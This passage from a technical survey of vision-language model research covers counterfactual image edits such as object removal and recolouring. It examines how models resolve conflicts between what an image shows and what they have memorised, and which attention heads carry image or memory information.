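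Shrestha and colleagues traced the improvement to a side effect of the extra penalty, which made the models fit their training data less closely and so learn less about which answers were common. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0 to 73.9 percent. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, both methods lowered test accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent. Shrestha and colleagues then tried a penalty that used no image regions and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. Applied to a fixed 1 percent of the training data, it gave 48.9 percent accuracy on VQA-CPv2.

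Training on the relevant regions improved the maps somewhat. The most influential region was among the three that people rated most relevant for 29.8 percent of correct answers with HINT and 19.8 percent with SCR, which was better than after training on irrelevant or random regions. Accuracy was just as high after training on the wrong regions, so the gain in accuracy had another cause. Without those runs, a reader would have concluded from the better maps and higher accuracy that the models had learned to use the right evidence.

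## Editing one region and checking the edit

Grey squares and blurred patches remove evidence from a picture without replacing it with anything meaningful. A controlled edit changes one property or object and keeps the rest of the picture as unchanged as possible. An attribute edit changes a property such as colour or shape so that the correct answer changes. A removal edit deletes the object the question asks about.

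An advantage of editing an attribute, such as color, is that there is a specific new answer to check for. If software turns the strawberry blue and the model's answer changes from "red" to "blue", the strangeness of the picture probably didn't cause the change, because a strange picture could have led to any answer. After a removal edit, the model should answer that it can't see a strawberry, which it can word in many ways.

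### Choosing the region

Researchers can edit either the object named in the question, which a detector or SAM can outline, or the region marked by an attribution map. Editing the named object gives every model the same edited image, so their results are comparable, but it can miss evidence that the question does not mention. Editing the marked region can reveal unexpected evidence, such as the snow behind a polar bear, but any errors in the map also affect the edit. If the answer stays the same after this edit, the map may have marked the wrong region, or other regions may support the same answer.

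An early method that chose regions by gradient comes from Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They used it to create training examples for models that pick an answer from a fixed list and receive each picture as a set of objects, with one feature vector per object. The method has four steps:

1. Keep the objects whose category names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer.
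2. Score each of these objects for the correct answer with the same sum of gradients that HINT and SCR used.
3. Starting with the highest score, delete objects until the deleted group $I^+$ satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I^+} e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} > 0.65$$

4. Train the model on the remaining objects with a new target answer.

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the first alone has a share of 0.67, so the method deletes only that one. If all three scores are equal, it deletes two objects.

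The edited pictures had no labels, so Chen and colleagues used the model to choose the new target answers. Suppose the question is about the colour of a man's tie and the method has deleted the tie. If the model can answer "green" from the deleted objects alone, the target for the rest of the picture becomes "not green". Otherwise the target stays the same. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), kept the gradient score but assigned answers less abruptly.

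On VQA-CPv2, deleting objects in this way raised the accuracy of the LMH model from 52.5 to 58.2 percent. Masking words in the questions as well raised it to 59.0 percent, and lowered accuracy on VQAv2 by 1.7 points. These gains do not show that the gradient picked the right objects, since Shrestha and colleagues found that accuracy on VQA-CPv2 can rise just as much when training favours the wrong regions. Deleting random objects would be a suitable comparison. After training, the most influential objects also had names closer to the words of the question and answer. However, step 1 had restricted deletion to objects with names close to those words, so this result partly follows from the training procedure.

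People can also choose the region. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) describes deleting the image features whose boxes overlapped human attention maps by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, it describes deleting the background, defined as features with an overlap below 0.8. The two deletions were not exact opposites, because both removed features with an overlap between 0.2 and 0.8.

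### Removing objects with inpainting

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, edited pixels instead of deleting feature vectors. They used an inpainting network to remove objects from photographs in the COCO dataset, which includes hand-drawn object masks, so they didn't need a detector. In one set of pictures, they removed an object that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, so the answer should have stayed the same. In the other, they removed one of the objects the model had to count, so the answer should have fallen by one.

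To keep the edits clean, Agarwal and colleagues removed only objects that filled at most 10 percent of the picture and hardly overlapped the objects relevant to the question. They used a list of synonyms to prevent the software from removing a person when the question used the word "biker" or "he". They included only questions to which all ten annotators had given the same answer.

Removing an irrelevant object from the picture changed 17.9 percent of the answers from the simplest of three then-current models, and 7.9 and 6.5 percent of those from the other two. On counting questions, when one of the counted objects was removed, each model failed to lower its count by one in about 80 percent of cases. Training on the edited pictures reduced this failure rate for one model from 78 to 53 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy.

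Some answers changed from wrong to right when an irrelevant object was removed. The models recognised one room as a kitchen, for example, only after a bowl was removed. Such changes made up between 2.6 and 6.9 percent of cases. Agarwal and colleagues consider this far too many for a random disturbance, because a random choice among 3,000 possible answers would almost never be correct. But a disturbance does not make all answers equally likely. If a model gives "bathroom" a probability of 0.42 and "kitchen" 0.41, almost any small change to the picture could reverse their order. The models may have treated the bowl as evidence of a bathroom, or "kitchen" may already have been a close second.

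The size of the removed object, and so of the inpainted area, made little difference to how often answers became wrong. For the simplest model, answers went from right to wrong in about 7 percent of cases when the object filled less than 1 percent of the picture, and in 8.7 percent when it filled 9 to 10 percent. However, the same result would occur if the model's answers were unstable under any edit.

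Three people checked 4,960 pictures in which removing an irrelevant object had changed at least one model's answer. All three agreed that the original answer was still correct for 91 percent of the pictures. For the rest, a changed answer may have been reasonable.

### How SegSub creates knowledge conflicts

Removal edits and attribute edits can both create knowledge conflicts, which Carragher's study of memorisation in WebQA recommends doing deliberately. Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *KOALA*, built a pipeline for this purpose, which they later renamed SegSub:

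1. Gemini 1.5 Flash extracts the noun for the object that the question is about.
2. SAM 2 outlines that object in each picture.
3. LaMa, an inpainting model, removes the object, or Stable Diffusion, an image generator, redraws it in another colour or shape.
4. A compressed version of Qwen2-VL-7B compares the original and the edited picture. The pipeline discards the edit if this model still finds the object in both pictures, or sees no difference in the colour or shape.
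5. The pipeline assigns the new correct answer.

The edited pictures produce three types of conflict. In a **parametric conflict**, an attribute edit creates a picture that conflicts with what the model may have stored in its weights, and the correct answer is the new colour or shape. In a **counterfactual conflict**, an edit removes the object the question is about, and the model should reply that the picture lacks the information. A **source conflict** needs a question with two pictures of the same thing, such as two views of a room. Carragher and colleagues edit only one of the two so that a detail differs between them, such as the colour of the ceiling, and the question has no definite answer.

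In the first version of the paper, two people judged whether the new answer matched the picture for 100 samples of each type.

| Conflict | Questions | Edited pictures | Samples kept | Answers judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | WebQA, colour and shape | 141,003 | 13,996 | 76% |
| Source | WebQA, colour and shape | the same | 9,088 | 82% |
| Counterfactual | WebQA, yes/no | 11,077 | 2,072 | 87% |
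| Counterfactual | VQAv2 | 49,742 | 9,595 | 92% |
| Counterfactual | OK-VQA | 4,648 | 474 | 93% |

The paper's total of 201,822 edited pictures excludes those for OK-VQA, but its total of 35,225 usable samples includes OK-VQA. Replacing an object's surface convincingly was harder than filling the gap left by a removed object. Only about one in ten attribute edits passed the quality check, compared with almost one in five removals for VQAv2.

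### What models did with the conflicts

Carragher and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, Phi-3-vision, Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o-mini. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models perform. After attribute edits, the models gave the old answer about 20 percent of the time. They detected fewer than 30 percent of the removals and fewer than 1 percent of the source conflicts. Given two contradictory images, they usually named one of the two colours or shapes, apparently at random.

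Carragher and colleagues conclude that the models were largely robust to parametric conflicts. The 20 percent figure may overstate the influence of memory. People judged 24 percent of the new answers wrong, and some of those pictures probably still showed the old colour. If all of them did, a model that read every picture perfectly would give the old answer 24 percent of the time. But many of the questions were a weak test of memory. A model is unlikely to have memorised the colour of one particular ceiling, and it might give the old answer more often after an edit to a strawberry.

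For removals, the software counted a reply as correct if it contained a phrase such as "not visible", "not enough" or "I cannot". In one picture, LaMa had removed a baseball bat, leaving a child with empty hands. When asked what the child was holding, ChatGPT replied, "There doesn't appear to be an object clearly visible in his hands." This is a good answer, but it seems to contain none of the listed phrases, so the software would probably have marked it wrong. The true recognition rate may therefore be higher than reported.

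LaMa also removed a bat from a picture of a batsman in a numbered shirt in a full stadium, and ChatGPT answered that he was holding a baseball bat. Carragher and colleagues think that such surroundings prime a model to name the missing object. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini rate from 1 to 10 how naturally each question arises from its picture. Models recognised fewer removals in pictures with higher ratings.

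The model may have used the picture even though its answer about the batsman was wrong. The stadium, the shirt and the man's stance are all visual evidence for a bat when combined with the general knowledge that batsmen hold bats. A faithful map might mark his shirt and arms. If the answer stays the same after an object is removed, it can therefore depend on the rest of the image as well as on general knowledge.

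The quality check kept a removal only if a compressed version of Qwen2-VL-7B reported that the object was not in both pictures. Qwen2-VL could apparently detect the absence when asked directly, with the original beside the edited picture, but it usually failed to mention that the object was missing when it later answered ordinary questions about the edited pictures. The check also gave Qwen2-VL an advantage on attribute edits, because it discarded changes that this model could not see.

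### Finetuning on edited pictures

Carragher and colleagues then finetuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, Phi-3-vision and Qwen2-VL-7B on the original and edited samples. The finetuned models recognised most kinds of conflict far more often, and their accuracy on unedited single-image questions from VQAv2 and WebQA rose by 5 to 10 percent. But on attribute edits, Phi-3 gave the old answer only 4 percent less often, and the other two models hardly changed.

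However, finetuning made the models worse at questions with two pictures. They replied that these questions were unanswerable even when nobody had edited either picture, and their accuracy on the unedited pairs became extremely low. About 38 percent of the training samples had "unanswerable" as the correct answer, and the models had evidently learned to associate it with pairs of pictures.

The finetuned models might also have learned to recognise traces of LaMa's editing instead of missing objects. To check, Carragher and colleagues paired questions with unrelated, unedited photographs. On WebQA questions, the finetuned Qwen2-VL recognised 80 percent of these mismatches, compared with 11 percent before finetuning. Phi-3 improved only from 30 to 36 percent, and on OK-VQA it fell from 37 to 27 percent. This is good evidence that Qwen2-VL doesn't rely on traces of editing, but weak evidence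 that Phi-3 doesn't. A stricter test would use photographs from which LaMa had removed something irrelevant to the question. A model that relied on traces of editing would wrongly call these questions unanswerable.

### Keeping only the edits that change an answer

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, extended this kind of editing to relations between objects. They started with yes/no questions from GQA and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with a single change. "Is the chair made of wood?" becomes a question about metal, "Is there a chair in this picture?" becomes one about a table, and a question about a cat to the left of a sofa becomes one about a cat to the right. A bounding box from the dataset or a detector locates the region, SAM outlines it, and an inpainting model called PowerPaint makes the change in the image. Wang and colleagues inspected the results and discarded about 10 percent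 because the edit had failed or altered something else.

They also measured how much each edit changed the picture's overall representation in LLaVA's visual encoder. For colour questions, the similarity between the original and the edited picture was 0.92, where 1 means identical. It was 0.60 when they masked the region and 0.69 when an image generator redrew the whole picture. High similarity is desirable, but it doesn't show that an edit worked, because an unchanged picture would score 1.

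Wang and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the model $f$ answered question $x$ correctly for the original picture $z$ and no longer gave that answer for the edited picture $\tilde{z}$:

$$f(x, z) = y, \qquad f(x, \tilde{z}) \neq y$$

This filter suits their purpose, which was to find the layers and attention heads that carry the relevant information. They replaced internal states from the edited picture with states from the original and measured how much of the original answer returned, which they could do only when the edit had changed the answer.

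However, the filter would remove the most important cases for a study of memory. If a model keeps answering "red" about a blue strawberry, the filter drops that case and keeps only those where the answer changed. The share of changed answers is then always 100 percent, so it doesn't measure how often the model relies on the picture.

The filter also keeps answers that changed by accident. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 answers depend on the edited region and all of them change, while 5 percent of the other 600 change because the edit disturbed the model. The filter keeps 430 answers, 30 of them accidental. If only 50 answers depended on the region, it would keep about 98, almost half of them accidental. The X-ray study by Xiong and colleagues reduced this problem by also requiring that edits outside the region leave the answer unchanged.

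### Controls for the edit and for the model

As with grey patches, an edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture can serve as a control, as in Agarwal and colleagues' removals of irrelevant objects. The control region should be about as prominent as the first, since changing a patch of sky is a weak comparison for changing the main object. It should also not contain a second copy of the evidence.

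Another control sends the picture through the editor without changing its content. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes instructing the editor to preserve the picture instead of removing an object. The effect of an edit was measured there as the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before and after:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \big|p_k^{\text{before}} - p_k^{\text{after}}\big|$$

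If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3, even though the answer is still "yes". Removing an object shifted the probabilities more than reconstruction alone did, so traces left by the editor did not account for the whole effect.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used placebo edits for the same purpose. On the two models they checked, these moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. They also added a control that needs no second edit, by asking another question about the same edited picture. Suppose they erase the microwave from a kitchen. One question asks about the microwave and the other about an unrelated object that was never there, such as a surfboard. The model's reliance on context is the difference between the two error rates:

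$$R = P(\text{wrong about the erased object}) - P(\text{wrong about the unrelated object})$$

If the model wrongly reports the microwave with probability 0.40 and the surfboard with probability 0.05, its reliance is 0.35. The subtraction removes a general tendency to answer "yes" and any general effect of the edited picture. It does not remove the effect of a faint outline of the microwave, which would affect only the question about the microwave. Across 18 models, reliance also predicted which models reported absent objects in unedited photographs, so the effect was not limited to edited pictures.

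Repeating the test with a different editor can further check the result, because each editor fills gaps according to its own training. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) reports a comparison of people and vision-language models that used Nano Banana 2 for the edits and was then repeated using MAT, an older type of inpainting model. MAT left visible flaws in some pictures, but the gap between people and models remained.

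A perception check tests whether the model under study can detect the change at all. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether visual information is available from whether the model follows it, and they probe availability by reconstructing the image. A simpler check is to show the model a close-up of the edited area and ask what colour it is. The close-up should not reveal what the object is, because a model that recognises a strawberry may answer "red" from memory.

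In a text-only check, the model answers the question without the picture, preferably several times or with its answer probabilities recorded. If the model does not favour "red" without the picture, memory is unlikely to explain a "red" answer after the edit. A question such as "What colour is the ceiling?" has no memorised answer, so it can be used to measure how well the model reads an edit, but not how it resolves a conflict between the picture and its memory.

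### Reading changed and unchanged answers

The same response can have several causes, and the controls help to distinguish them. The table uses a picture of a red strawberry and the question "What colour is the strawberry?"

| Edit | Answer afterwards | Possible explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry turned blue | "blue" | The model read the colour from the picture | Same edit with another colour |
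| Berry turned blue | "red" | Memory prevailed, the model could not see the change, or part of the berry is still red | Perception check and a look at the edit |
| Berry turned blue | "purple" | The edit mixed the colours, or the model misread them | A look at the edit |
| Berry removed | "I see no strawberry" | The model noticed the absence, or it noticed signs of editing | Removal of something irrelevant |
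| Berry removed | "red" | Memory, the surroundings, or a trace of the berry | Text-only check and removal of the trace |
| Berry removed | "green" | The model described what filled the gap | A look at the edit |
| Equal-sized edit elsewhere | A new colour | The answer is unstable, or evidence lay there too | Inpainting without a change |

Removing an object often leaves traces because a segmenter outlines the object without its shadow or reflection. Carragher and colleagues list both among the traces their pipeline left. If a removed strawberry leaves a red reflection on a white bowl, a model that answers "red" may have correctly used the reflection. Widening the mask can remove the reflection, but it may also erase part of the bowl.

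Checking for these explanations can change a result considerably. Suppose a model still answers "red" for 24 of 100 strawberries after software was supposed to turn them blue. Of those 24, 9 are still partly red. In another 8 cases, the model cannot name the new colour in a close-up. That leaves 7 cases, and in 2 of them the model does not favour "red" without the picture. Memory is then a good explanation for the other 5, which is about 5 percent of the 91 successful edits, compared with 24 percent in the raw count. The 8 perception failures are still errors, but they need a different remedy, such as a sharper picture.

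### What newer image editors improve

Newer editors follow written instructions, so they can make changes that are hard to make by filling a mask. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses instructions such as giving an animal a certain number of legs, turning an object to face another way and changing the shape of a traffic sign. It presents its acceptance rates as evidence that unambiguous pictures of this kind remain difficult to generate. Human reviewers likewise rejected more than 95 percent of the edited images for CAFE, the 2026 benchmark of misleading cues.

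For simpler changes, a larger share of edits now seems usable. *Counterfactual Tests* used Qwen-Image-Edit to remove small objects, and 35.5 percent of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1 percent from another passed its filters. With Qwen-Image-3.0, *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports successful edits for 4,396 of 5,079 samples, or 86.6 percent, at about 0.13 yuan per attempt. The instructions allowed only one local change and ruled out tiny details and new camera angles, so this rate applies to edits chosen for feasibility. The studies also defined success differently, so their rates are hard to compare with SegSub's 10 to 19 percent.

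The edits that survive filtering have not clearly improved. In *Counterfactual Tests*, three people checked 60 pairs of pictures and said in 93.3 percent of their judgements that the editor had removed the intended object correctly. People had judged 87 to 93 percent of SegSub's removal samples correct, although they were checking the new answer instead of the removal. For removals, the main gain may be that researchers discard fewer pictures.

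Editors that follow instructions can also alter parts of the picture that nobody asked them to change, so researchers need to check where the changes fall. *Counterfactual Tests* rejects an edit if more than 20 percent of the pixels changed. It then has Grounding DINO and SAM outline the object, and requires at least half of the changed pixels to lie inside that outline:

$$\frac{|\text{changed} \cap \text{object}|}{|\text{changed}|} \geq 0.5$$

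This rule catches changes outside the object's outline but not incomplete edits. If an object covers 1,000 pixels and the editor changes only 300 of them and nothing outside the outline, the edit still gets a perfect score of 1. The software also compares greyscale versions of the pictures, so it could miss a red object that turned green at the same brightness. This matters for a smaller set of colour edits that went through the same filters.

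*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires edits by FLUX.2 and Gemini Image to make enough change inside the outline and little outside it. The first requirement can catch an unfinished edit. For an added object, the outline has to come from the edited picture, because the object is not in the original.

Changes in the overall look of a picture are harder to detect with an outline. In *Distill the Visual Evidence*, Qwen-Image-3.0 returned every picture at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so an original of another shape would differ from its edited version everywhere. *In-Context Learning* reduces such differences by having the same image model regenerate the ordinary examples without changing the correct answer. Researchers can also paste the edited region back into the original photograph, which keeps every other pixel the same, but they must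 make sure the seam doesn't become a clue.

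## What models do when the image contradicts memory

An image contradicts a model's memory only if the model has memorised an answer to the question and can detect the altered property in the picture. A text-only check tests the first condition, and a perception check tests the second.

### Checking both conditions

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked the items in their dataset, WHOOPS-AHA!, using text alone and discarded those for which the picture's answer was already the more probable one.

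Lietzow and colleagues kept a recoloured picture only if the model gave the new colour when asked about the object "here" and the original colour when asked what it is "usually". This strict check removes every case in which the model gives the new colour when asked about the usual one. It removed at least 44 percent of the pictures for every model.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* used ordinary pictures instead. Five models identified the subject and gave the right count for all the unaltered animals, logos, flags and boards they were shown. This is weaker evidence that a model remembers the usual count and can detect a change to it. The model could have counted a dog's four legs without remembering anything, and a correct count of four doesn't show that it could detect a fifth.

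### Edited photographs and scenes generated to be odd

Researchers can compare a model's answers to a recoloured photograph and to the original, which differs only in colour. WHOOPS!, the collection on which WHOOPS-AHA! is based, contains 500 implausible scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun. These scenes cover many more topics than colour, but they have no ordinary versions for comparison. Researchers can compare the answers with and without the picture, but they cannot separate the effect of the sun from that of the drawing style or the bright sky.

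Some tests combine the two approaches. *Vision Language Models are Biased* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate ordinary animals and then add one leg to each. But image generators are also biased towards the usual. When asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo, Gemini often drew four.

The risk that a generated picture lacks the intended change depends on which property is altered. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports an acceptance rate of 88.9 percent for generated pictures with an altered colour, but only 36.4 percent for those with an altered count. Pictures for counting tests therefore need more careful inspection. If a reviewer misses that a dog still has four legs when the number was meant to change, the correct answer "four" will look like an error caused by memory.

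### Recoloured objects in Visual CounterFact

The blue strawberry comes from Visual CounterFact, a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built in four steps:

1. They chose objects with a typical colour, using lists of properties that people had named and estimates from GPT-4o.
2. They searched for a picture of each object on a white background and used GPT-4o to pick the most realistic one with the typical colour.
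3. They took the five common colours that LLaVA-NeXT considered least likely for the object and selected one, avoiding close pairs such as red and orange.
4. They outlined the object with SAM 2 and shifted the hue inside the mask, which preserved texture and shading.

This gave 575 pairs of pictures. For another 877 pairs about size, Golovanevsky and colleagues resized the outlined objects and placed them side by side on a dashed line, so that a fly could be larger than a strawberry.

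Three models were asked either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" The table gives their percentage accuracy on the colour questions.

| Model | "this", original | "this", recoloured | "most", original | "most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

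Recolouring hardly affected answers about the object in view. Most errors were disagreements between neighbouring hues, such as gold and yellow. But accuracy on the "most" questions fell by 40 to 46 points, because the models often gave the colour in the picture as the usual one. With these pictures, the models' main problem was relying too much on the image.

The pictures make that result more likely, because each shows one object on a white background, and any part of the object's surface is enough to identify its colour.

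### How the leading answer changes across layers

Golovanevsky and colleagues also examined at which layer the answer based on the image overtakes the memorised one. They got a provisional answer from each layer by applying the logit lens to the last position in the sequence, where the model forms its answer.

In LLaVA-NeXT, when the question was about "most" strawberries and the picture showed an unusual colour, the probability of the memorised colour rose in the middle and later layers, but the probability of the pictured colour overtook it in the final layers. When the question was about "this" strawberry, the pictured colour was usually more probable from the middle layers onwards.

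The pattern was weaker in other models. The leading colour switched at least once in 58 percent of LLaVA-NeXT's samples, 25 percent of Qwen2-VL's and 11 percent of Janus-Pro's. In Janus-Pro, switches towards the memorised colour were slightly more frequent than switches away from it.

A provisional answer in a middle layer may also have no influence on the final one. To test for an influence, Golovanevsky and colleagues changed the internal states directly. For each recoloured picture, they subtracted the state produced by the "most" question from the state produced by the "this" question, and averaged the differences over the dataset. If $h_{l,i}$ is the state at the last position in layer $l$ for picture $i$, and $D$ is the number of pictures, the result is

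$$S_l = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{l,i}^{\text{this}} - h_{l,i}^{\text{most}}\big)$$

Adding this vector to the last position in several layers switched an average of 92.5 percent of colour answers and 74.6 percent of size answers from the memorised answer to the one in the picture. Subtracting it steers answers back toward memory. These layers therefore hold information that affects which answer the model gives. However, the vector comes from a difference between two questions, so it may partly encode "answer about this object" rather than "trust the image".

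### Completing a sentence about an impossible scene

WHOOPS-AHA! uses sentences with the last word missing rather than questions. For the picture of the wolf, GPT-4o wrote "The wolf is howling at the" and listed words that fit common sense, such as "moon" and "night", and words that fit the picture, such as "sun" and "daylight". For each model, Ortu and colleagues chose the common-sense word that was most probable without the picture and the picture-based word that was most probable with it.

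Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78 percent. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17 percent and "sun" reached 26 percent. In Gemma3-12B, "moon" fell from about 100 percent to 0.02 percent, and "sun" reached 44 percent.

Ortu and colleagues discarded items that failed the text-only check, leaving 436 for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma3. By design, the common-sense word led in all of these without the picture. With the picture, that word led in only 27 percent of items for LLaVA-NeXT and 24 percent for Gemma3.

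These percentages compare the logits of only two words, and the model might have generated a third. The choice of words also slightly favours the picture, because Ortu and colleagues chose the picture's word for its high probability with the picture present, but chose the common-sense word without the picture. If the wolf scene makes "moon" less probable but leaves "night" fairly probable, the comparison does not count "night" as a common-sense answer.

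### Twenty heads for memory and twenty for the image

Ortu and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that favour one word over the other. They applied the logit lens to the output of every attention head at the last position. Only a few of LLaVA-NeXT's 1,024 heads and Gemma3's 768 strongly favoured either word, and most of these were in the last layers. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, tended to favour the common-sense word.

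They selected the 20 heads that most favoured common sense, here called memory heads, and the 20 that most favoured the picture, called image heads. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image heads directed about 60 percent of their attention to image tokens, compared with 28 percent for memory heads and an average of 22 percent across all heads.

To test whether these heads affect the answer, Ortu and colleagues multiplied their attention weights at the last position. They changed the weights on image tokens in the image heads and the weights on text tokens in the memory heads:

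$$A_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{image}}, \qquad A_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1+\lambda)\,A_{\text{text}}$$

A positive λ strengthens memory and a negative λ strengthens the image. With λ between −3 and 3, LLaVA-NeXT favoured common sense in 16 to 74 percent of items. Gemma3 started at 18 percent, below the 24 percent in the first experiment, and reached 83 percent. Applying the same change to 100 random heads had little effect.

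The strongest settings reverse the image heads' contribution. At λ = 3, their factor is 1 − 3 = −2, so they subtract twice the image information they would normally add. The common-sense word fell from an average rank of 3 to 31 among all the words LLaVA-NeXT could generate next. It ranked above the picture's word in 74 percent of items, but the model would probably have generated neither word in many of them. The experiment shows that these heads can shift the balance between the two words, but it provides much less evidence about whether a user would see the memorised answer.

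Ortu and colleagues also tested whether the image heads are necessary for all visual tasks. They set those heads' attention to the image to zero on 1,000 yes/no questions from POPE. Accuracy stayed at 84 percent for Gemma3 and 87 percent for LLaVA-NeXT, while removing the whole picture lowered it to 50 percent, which is chance. They conclude that the heads specialise in conflicts. But the heads could also help name what is in a picture, with other parts of the model able to replace them when the answer is only "yes" or "no". Naming colours in ordinary photographs would be a closer comparison.

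Many of the heads carry over to a second dataset. When Ortu and colleagues repeated the selection on the colour pictures from Visual CounterFact, they found 13 of the same 20 image heads in LLaVA-NeXT, 14 of 20 in Gemma3, and 10 of the same 20 memory heads in each model.

### Comparing the heads with gradients and SAM 3 masks

The attention of the image heads also gives a map of where they look in the picture. Ortu and colleagues compared this map with a gradient map. For each map, they set the image tokens it marked to zero and measured how often the common-sense word again scored higher than the word that matched the image.

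LLaVA-NeXT went back to the common-sense word in many items when the 10 to 30 percent of patches that its image heads attended to most were removed. The share of such items levelled off at around 80 percent as more patches were removed. Removing patches with large gradients had a smaller effect, and removing random patches had almost none. The image's influence therefore came largely from limited areas that the heads helped to locate. However, scattered random patches are a weak control, as they are in other removal tests.

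The gradient map used the size of the gradient of the picture's word with respect to each input image token. Unlike Grad-CAM, it did not multiply the gradient by the token's values or keep the sign. A patch that strongly lowers the logit for "sun" therefore gets the same score as one that strongly raises it, even though removing the first patch would make "sun" more likely. Grad-CAM and the propagation method from Chefer and colleagues both discard negative evidence, so they might have done better. The image heads also had an advantage, since Ortu and colleagues had selected them for favouring the picture's word on this kind of item.

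For a second comparison, they outlined the unexpected object in 20 randomly chosen pictures with SAM 3, such as the oranges in a surgical scene. If O is the set of image tokens on the object, B the set on the background and $A_i$ the score of token i, the attribution ratio is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O} A_i}{\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} A_j}$$

A ratio of 1 means the object and the background have the same average score. The table gives the median for the 20 pictures, with the interquartile range in brackets.

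| Map | Gemma3 | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|
| Image heads | 4.41 (1.09–7.85) | 2.05 (1.48–3.33) |
| Gradient size | 1.74 (1.09–2.01) | 1.88 (1.26–2.44) |
| Random heads | 0.92 (0.71–1.22) | 1.09 (0.86–1.25) |

The image heads had a clear lead in Gemma3 and a small one in LLaVA-NeXT. Even in Gemma3, they barely favoured the object in a quarter of the pictures. A high ratio also leaves room for a lot of attention elsewhere. If the object covers 5 percent of the tokens, a ratio of 4.41 puts only about 19 percent of the attention on it:

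$$\frac{0.05 \times 4.41}{0.05 \times 4.41 + 0.95} \approx 0.19$$

With only 20 pictures, a few poor masks could change the medians noticeably, and SAM 3 makes more errors on objects that look unusual. The ratio also measures plausibility, so the removal experiment is better evidence that the answers depended on the marked patches.

### Vision as the default

Lietzow and colleagues studied the internal competition with a different method, activation patching. They ran a model on the same recoloured picture with the "here" question and with the "usually" question. They then copied the output of one component from the first run into the second, or the reverse, and measured how far the answer moved. With Δ as the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue", the restoration score is

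$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Suppose Δ is 4 in the "usually" run and −6 in the "here" run. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises Δ from −6 to −1, the score is 5/10, or 0.5, meaning that head alone accounts for half of the difference in Δ between the runs.

In five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, only 2.5 to 4.8 percent of heads had a strong effect in either direction. Most of these heads promoted the answer of the run they came from. When Lietzow and colleagues set the outputs of all the promoting heads to zero, the answer to the "usually" question changed from the memorised colour to the one in the picture in 68 to 96 percent of cases. The answer to the "here" question changed in only 0.8 to 7.5 percent. The researchers conclude that models follow the picture by default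 and need a small set of heads to bring in memory instead.

When the analysis was repeated on scenes from WHOOPS!, such as a snowplough clearing sand, removing the promoting heads changed 38 to 59 percent of the memory-based answers and 4 to 14 percent of the picture-based ones. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable items, and for LLaVA-NeXT the difference could easily be due to chance.

The two runs use the same picture but ask different questions, which Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A head that only detects the word "usually" would have the same effect as one that weighs memory against the image. If that head were removed, the model would answer as if the question were about the object in view and name its colour.

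A further test identified attention heads by keeping the question the same and changing the picture. Removing these heads changed between 1.8 and 40.6 percent of picture-based answers, depending on the model. The upper figure suggests that at least one model also depends substantially on a limited group of heads to read the picture.

To separate the two roles, they propose crossing both questions with both pictures. If E is a head's effect on the logit difference, the quantity of interest is

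$$\big[E(\text{usually, blue}) - E(\text{usually, red})\big] - \big[E(\text{here, blue}) - E(\text{here, red})\big]$$

where the colour is that of the berry in the picture. For a head that responds only to the question, both brackets are zero. A head that acts mainly when memory and the picture disagree would give a clearly different result.

### Telling a model to use or ignore the picture

*Seeing or Knowing?* by Li and colleagues compares several kinds of conflict between image and memory in the same models. Its benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 unusual pictures that people inspected, with questions about colour, size, count, weight, or place and time. Each model answers every question twice, once when told to consider only the image and once when told to ignore it. The two answers count as correct only if the model favours what the picture shows the first time and what it has memorised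 the second time.

Six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, got an average of 14.7 percent of pairs right before additional training. Their answers tended to follow the picture for colour and size, and memory for count, weight, and place and time, so a study that tested only colour would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that tested only counting.

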